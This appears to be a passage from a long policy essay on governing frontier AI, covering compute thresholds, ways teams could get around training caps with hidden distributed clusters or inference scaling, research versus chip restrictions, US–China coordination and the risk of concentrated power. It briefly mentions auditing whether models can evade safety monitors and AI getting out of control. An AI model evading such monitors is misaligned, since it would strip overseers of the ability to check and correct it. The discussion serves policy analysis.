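The experiments also used networks with at most 29 million weights, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trend to thousands of times more compute. The estimates leave out reinforcement learning and improvements in training data. A forum contributor disputes such low figures in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, citing open models whose newer training recipes cut the compute needed for a given score on one common-sense test more than tenfold.

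More fundamentally, the past may not be a guide to research under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because runs were getting larger. If a cap stopped that growth, they could turn to methods for small runs. Nobody has observed a long period in which leading AI researchers had to do this.

### Ways around a limit on training

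A team could also break a limit by combining small clusters. Distributed training divides a run among computers in different places, which exchange updates over the internet. Suppose ten hidden clusters of 16 H100s worked together without losing efficiency, and research cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. After two years, training a model to a capability that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about 16 days.

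Real clusters would lose some efficiency in exchanging data, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lower limits would require inspectors to monitor more people, and a competent team might disguise its traffic.

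Inference scaling improves a model's results without more training. A "reasoning" model does better on hard problems if it can work on them for longer, so the owner of a permitted model can get better answers by using more compute on each one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer costs much more. If dangerous results required a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. But if a few chips were enough, governments would have to monitor inference on small clusters as well.

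A new approach to AI that needed far less compute could make the thresholds useless. This is the most speculative of the three dangers, and the only one that tighter limits on chips might not fix.

### Is training compute the right thing to count?

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Her reason was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer models often outperform much larger old ones. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, did better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and by the usual rule of thumb it took about a fifth of the compute to train. Hooker recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures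 of risk.

Anthropic said on December 4, 2026, that most of its Claude models that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which supports this criticism. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reader cautioned that because Anthropic said only "most", the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he can't see their figures. The lower threshold might therefore affect Anthropic more than most of them, which makes its advice more credible.

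backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. For small clusters that is premature. At half speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 6,300 H100s busy for a year, and 16 of them busy for four centuries. But 6,300 chips is only about 1% of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A state with hidden chips could therefore be a danger much sooner than a private group.

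One response is to update thresholds more often. In their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models are covered, since it can act faster than a legislature. The agency would still need to know how efficient current methods are, which most companies keep secret.

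Another response is to measure what models can do. McCandlish wants rules to depend on a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a measure based mainly on perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to pass a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI.

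Kaplan replies that perplexity sets a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the capability index, so a limit on perplexity might have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Such a limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that companies divide text into different units, so their raw perplexity figures are not comparable.

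According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. This would measure the danger better than a count of operations, but only for models that auditors can test. Nobody can score a model's capabilities before it is trained, and a secret project will not submit a score. Governments would still need to count compute to find out who was training a large model and to stop a run before it finished.

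### Restrict compute or research?

The argument for restricting compute first is that it does not require everyone's cooperation. One laboratory can defeat a research ban everywhere by publishing a forbidden method, but a chip limit can work even if everybody knows how to build the model. Chips are also easier to control than an idea that may fit on one page, because few factories can make them. Limiting chips slows research too, because AI researchers learn mainly from experiments.

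Advocates of research restrictions reply that researchers can make a lot of conceptual progress with the chips they already have. Barnett found that half the innovations needed little hardware, which supports this argument. He therefore thinks compute caps probably have to be combined with other measures, such as legal limits on research.

Forethought argues from the evidence on scale that limiting compute would be more useful alone than banning research. Many new methods will bring little benefit if training runs stay small, so a compute limit reduces the need for a research ban. A research ban becomes less effective if runs keep growing, because the same methods become easier to notice. If nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario would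 face this problem, since it slows algorithmic progress while training runs grow a millionfold, from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035.

Whether a compute cap would hold probably depends most on how long it has to last. A cap alone could plausibly hold for a year or two, unless methods improve at close to the highest estimated rate. But after ten years of even 2.1-fold annual improvement, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 21 hours on 16 H100s. The requirement would stay above 10²² FLOP for the whole decade only if progress slowed to less than about 1.6-fold a year. A strict cap might slow progress that much if most future methods depend on scale, but a government that could not accept the risk of being wrong would need to restrict research as well, or keep lowering the cap.

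### Act early, or prepare and wait?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if governments put off these decisions until the danger is clearer, some options would be gone. It describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and grades how easily they could recover.

| Recovery | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms, a new approach to AI, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
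| Difficult | 6 | Untracked chips, effective distributed training, society's dependence on AI |
| Possible | 4 | Company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

Once a method is published, nobody can make it secret again. A dangerous model is almost as hard to get rid of, even if its developer never releases it. Training normally creates many copies of the weights, and those of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it would have no way to prove this to a rival government.

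Barnett also sees no clear warning signs before these points. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and a model's abilities are unknown until somebody trains it. He recommends acting early on measures that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries, and encouraging small customers to rent chips instead of buying them.

Winter and Bullock also want governments to prepare early, but for a different reason. They think AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. They therefore want governments to spend almost any amount on expertise, reporting rules, audits and model testing, but to avoid rules that would slow innovation. They point out that officials often regulate new technology badly when they act too soon. For instance, the personal computer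 made a 1992 American law on home taping largely obsolete almost at once. Bad rules can also be hard to remove.

The two plans share many first steps, including reports from developers and protection for whistleblowers. They conflict when keeping an option open requires a restriction now. An expert agency might identify a dangerous training method but be unable to stop it from spreading if the paper were already public. But a ban on such papers would hold back research immediately, for a danger that might never appear. The case for acting early is stronger for chips than for research, because a register costs little and lost chips are hard to find.

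Waiting would also be wiser if a pause merely stored up progress and released it suddenly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's point that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train models. Chipmakers might also keep producing chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If the compute available kept growing at that rate during a two-year cap, and training methods improved threefold a year, developers could make a jump equivalent to about 150 times more compute when the cap ended ((4.1 × 3)² ≈ 151).

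The harm in a sudden jump after a pause is that developers would skip the models in between, which safety researchers could have studied and society could have adapted to. Developers would be no further ahead than if the pause had never happened, so the jump does not show that a pause brings dangerous AI sooner. It would be smaller if a lack of compute had also slowed research. But Forethought notes that a method that cuts the compute needed threefold in today's runs might cut it a hundredfold in much larger ones. Developers could therefore gain a great deal at once by applying such a method to all the new chips.

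A government could reduce the danger by raising the cap gradually. Five increases of just under threefold would cover the 150-fold gap, with time to test new models after each one. The government would have to keep its inspectors and chip records after the pause had formally ended, when companies would be most impatient to use what they had learned.

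## Would restrictions hand the lead to rivals or concentrate power?

A cap in one country does not bind developers anywhere else. If American companies have to wait while Chinese ones carry on, the cap may change who builds the most powerful AI without delaying it much. A limit that binds every country would address this, but whoever enforced it would need a great deal of power, so solving the problem of rivals can make the concentration of power worse.

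### The case that no country can slow AI alone

Steven Koonin, a fellow of Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but can't control its development. Dozens of countries develop AI, the main methods are public, and companies sell the computing power, so no government can stop all of this alone.

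Koonin expects an international limit to fail as well, partly because nobody could verify it. Making a nuclear weapon takes large plants and rare materials. Even a biological weapons programme may leave traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or mass vaccination of the country's own people. But an observer outside a data centre could hardly tell whether its computers were training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

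He also expects governments to break their promises once keeping them becomes expensive, as many have done with climate agreements. AI brings military power as well as wealth, so a country that kept its word while a rival cheated would put its security at risk. A closed state could cheat more easily than a democracy, because outsiders could see whether the democracy was complying.

The last problem is that giving up better AI would slow progress in medicine, farming and weather forecasting, whereas most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons. Koonin expects oncologists, farmers and software developers to oppose a long halt. He calls a rule that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

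His argument about self-interest is the hardest to answer, because better inspections would not remove the temptation to cheat. But he exaggerates how easily anyone can build an advanced model. He says a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, and gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights trained on rented chips. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, much less than frontier models generally take. It would still keep 1,000 H100s busy for nearly five months at half speed and cost about $20 million at $5.60 an hour for each chip. The cloud company would also have a record of the chip-hours.

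In the comparison with weather forecasting, Koonin also assumes that inspectors have to stay outside. AI Frontiers argues that if inspectors were resident at a site, an unapproved training run there would be like a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. This applies only to sites that inspectors know about.

### What could move abroad?

Koonin points out that a bank can't easily escape its supervisors, because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its regulator could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or release its models openly, though Koonin gives no examples of companies doing this. The danger differs between restrictions on primary research, applied research and access to compute.

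Researchers can move most easily. In 2001 the stem-cell biologist Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in England, where he could get public money for work on human embryonic cells. Most American biologists stayed, and in 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. A national ban on AI research would apply in every state, so it might drive more scientists abroad. Many of America's AI researchers were born in other countries and could go home. Export law could forbid them from sharing a company's unpublished methods, but it would be hard to enforce once they had left.

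Moving a large training run is harder because 100,000 H100s need about 125 megawatts of power, and few places have that much to spare. But the November 2026 rule on chip exports exempts American-owned users, so an American company could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia and use them to train a model that a domestic law prohibited. Congress could prevent this by making a licensing law apply to American companies wherever they train.

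A company would have to stop being an American company to escape such a law. It might then lose its American customers, many of its staff and its supply of Nvidia chips, so it depends on its home country almost as much as a bank does. A start-up would have less to lose. A company could release its model's weights more quickly than it could move, and the release would be impossible to reverse, but a leading company would be giving away its main product.

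Chip factories are the hardest to move, because they depend on specialised suppliers and take years to build, but chips are easier to ship. If the United States limited how many chips its own companies could use and did nothing else, Nvidia would have a strong reason to sell the rest abroad, which would increase the compute available to rivals. To avoid this, the government would have to keep its export controls or limit production too.

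### How much time would an American limit buy?

The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one in early December 2026. MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months, so it wants an agreement with China.

Lifland and colleagues reply that domestic limits would also slow China. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. They may also steal American algorithms and weights. If American companies progressed more slowly, there would be less to copy.

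The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If half of it does, and an American rule cuts American progress to a third of its former speed, Chinese progress would fall to two thirds of its former speed (½ + ½ × ⅓). Chinese companies that started three months behind would then catch up after nine months, compared with four and a half if they copied nothing. The half is a guess, but the example suggests that copying could delay the catch-up by a valuable few months, though not enough for a unilateral limit to last for years.

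Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because a company in the lead has nobody better to copy. The blog post *America First* points out that the case for global coordination assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, estimates in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that, at recent rates of algorithmic progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to match a leader that had paused. China's share of compute is not much larger than that, yet China is only months behind, probably in part because it can copy. Without American advances to copy, it might progress much more slowly.

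Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and putting them to work sooner in robots, drones and weapons. If that is right, a short American delay at the frontier would have little effect on who wins. But if China expected to be a year or two behind and found itself only three months behind, it might become more ambitious.

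### Would both countries rather stop?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the other to leave. He illustrates this with made-up risks:

| What happens | Chance of human extinction | Who leads if humanity survives |
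|---|---|---|
| Your country builds superintelligence first | 50% | Your country |
| The rival builds it first | 60% | The rival |
| Neither country rushes | 10% | Something in between |

If its rival is rushing, a country should rush too, because winning brings a lower risk and a better outcome. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction but gives the country more control over the future.

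Whether a government would accept that exchange depends on how much it dislikes its rival. Score a world led by your own country at 100, extinction at 0 and a world led by the rival at *r*, and assume that the in-between world is worth the average of the two. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and holding back together is worth

0.9 × (100 + *r*) ÷ 2.

Holding back is better if *r* is above about 11. A government would therefore keep to a mutual slowdown even if it thought a world led by its rival was only an eighth as good as one led by itself. It would rush only if it considered its rival's leadership almost as bad as extinction. Some officials may nearly hold that view. An essay in Lawfare warns that the loser of an AI race could face annihilation in a war, although the essay considers the race misguided.

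The calculation also assumes that both governments believe the risks are high. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that considered them imaginary would rush whatever its rival did and would see no reason to sign an agreement. Inspections can reassure a government that wants to stop and fears being cheated, but they wouldn't give this one a reason to stop.

### What governments said in 2026

China has criticised the calls for a slowdown but has not rejected all limits. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A day later Guo called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. According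 to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that no single country or company could find an effective solution alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

China already regulates AI extensively, including through compulsory registration and testing of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's rules as the most detailed in the world and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. The Chinese government is evidently willing to control its own companies, but letting American inspectors check their data centres would be a much larger step.

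The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged the United States and China to use their September summit to start making time for safety work. The two governments agreed to a smaller step, a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

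In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence" would also let the two governments share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

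These steps are close to what Koonin recommends. He rejects a comprehensive treaty but supports narrow agreements on autonomous weapons, AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems, where the harm is severe and the legitimate benefits are few. An incident channel might also help build the trust needed for a broader agreement, though it would not let either country check what the other is training.

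Britain wants to go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
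- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these measures limits compute, research or the pace of development. The first could become a restriction if a developer had to stop whenever it could not show that people were able to step in, but the proposal does not include that requirement.

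Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact would need Trump's support, but he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That would spare British companies from accepting limits alone, but no country will adopt limits if every government waits for the others. Lifland and colleagues suggest that it may be better to begin with domestic rules and extend them by agreement later. A country that has already limited its own companies can also make a more credible offer to a rival, although it has less left to bargain with.

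### How restraint could centralise AI

Carlsmith supports serious work on restraining AI and thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute. He worries most that international restraint could leave control of AI too concentrated.

He is less worried about regulation within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration can approve aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers can keep competing. An AI regulator could likewise study one company's secrets without passing them to another.

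Rival countries have no neutral regulator. Suppose an American company asked an international body to approve its next model. The reviewers would need details of the training method, and the United States would fear that some of them worked for China. If they leaked the method, a secret Chinese project could use it on any chips that had escaped monitoring, which would weaken the agreement the review was meant to support.

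Governments could avoid the problem in several ways, each with drawbacks. They could share their methods openly, but the leading country would give up its advantage, and separate national projects might merge into one. They could forbid all further progress, but they would have no procedure for approving a safe system or ending the ban. Alternatively, a single country or alliance could impose limits on everyone else while judging its own projects itself. That would avoid sharing secrets with rivals, but it might require overwhelming military superiority, perhaps based on AI. Carlsmith considers this dangerous even if the dominant countries are democracies.

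He also takes the opposite danger seriously. A slowdown could give authoritarian governments time to catch up, and one of them might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. He complains that people who worry about AI safety often refuse to admit this trade-off.

### Who would gain under each option?

| Option | Who would gain power | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret research | Officials with access and the few companies they trust | Expiry dates, review by courts and legislators |
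| Licences | The regulator and companies that already have approved models | Published tests, deadlines, appeals |
| Chip controls | Governments that control supply and owners of existing chips | Joint decisions by several countries, narrow rules |
| One joint or national AI project | Whoever directs the project | Separate bodies to build, inspect and approve |

Secret research is probably the most dangerous of the first three. The people who decided what to keep secret could also use it, and outsiders would not know how far ahead they were. Influence would shift from companies to governments, particularly armed forces. Voters can't judge a programme they don't know about, so secrecy would weaken the advantage some people see in this shift, which is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A complete ban on research would avoid giving insiders better AI, though the power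 to monitor scientists could still be abused.

A licensing authority has less power than a body that builds or owns the models itself. Published rules would make it harder for officials to favour a friendly company or punish a critic, but would do less to help newcomers compete with companies that already had approved models.

Chip controls mostly shift power between countries. The United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. China would have little reason to accept an agreement that froze everyone's holdings, because it would preserve that advantage. Equal limits would require the United States to give up most of its advantage. The rest of the world has less than a fifth of the total. Under MIRI's draft agreement, only the United States and China would start with a veto, so countries such as Britain, India and Brazil could not block decisions.

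### Would unrestricted development concentrate power more?

Leaving AI unregulated would not prevent power from concentrating. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. If one of them automated its research before the others, its lead could grow until nobody could catch up, and its executives or its government would control the resulting AI. MIRI cites this prospect to defend intrusive inspections.

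Carlsmith accepts that ordinary AI development could concentrate power in companies or governments, and that restraint might give societies time to build checks against this. Even a government that doubted AI would escape control might join an agreement to stop a rival from seizing military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, setting expiry dates and requiring transparency. But he warns that a pause could make matters worse. Although researchers seldom forget what they have learned about safety, a government can use the extra time to entrench itself.

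The greater danger depends partly on how long a lead lasts. While several companies and two countries remain within months of one another, competition limits what any of them can do, and a single controlled project would remove that limit. If automated research let the leader pull away, competition would offer little protection, and the case for restricting the leader would be much stronger. A government could prepare for this by keeping chip records, using outside auditors and having the power to stop particular training runs, without taking over the companies or merging their work. Officials could still abuse the power to stop training runs, but they would not also control the AI.
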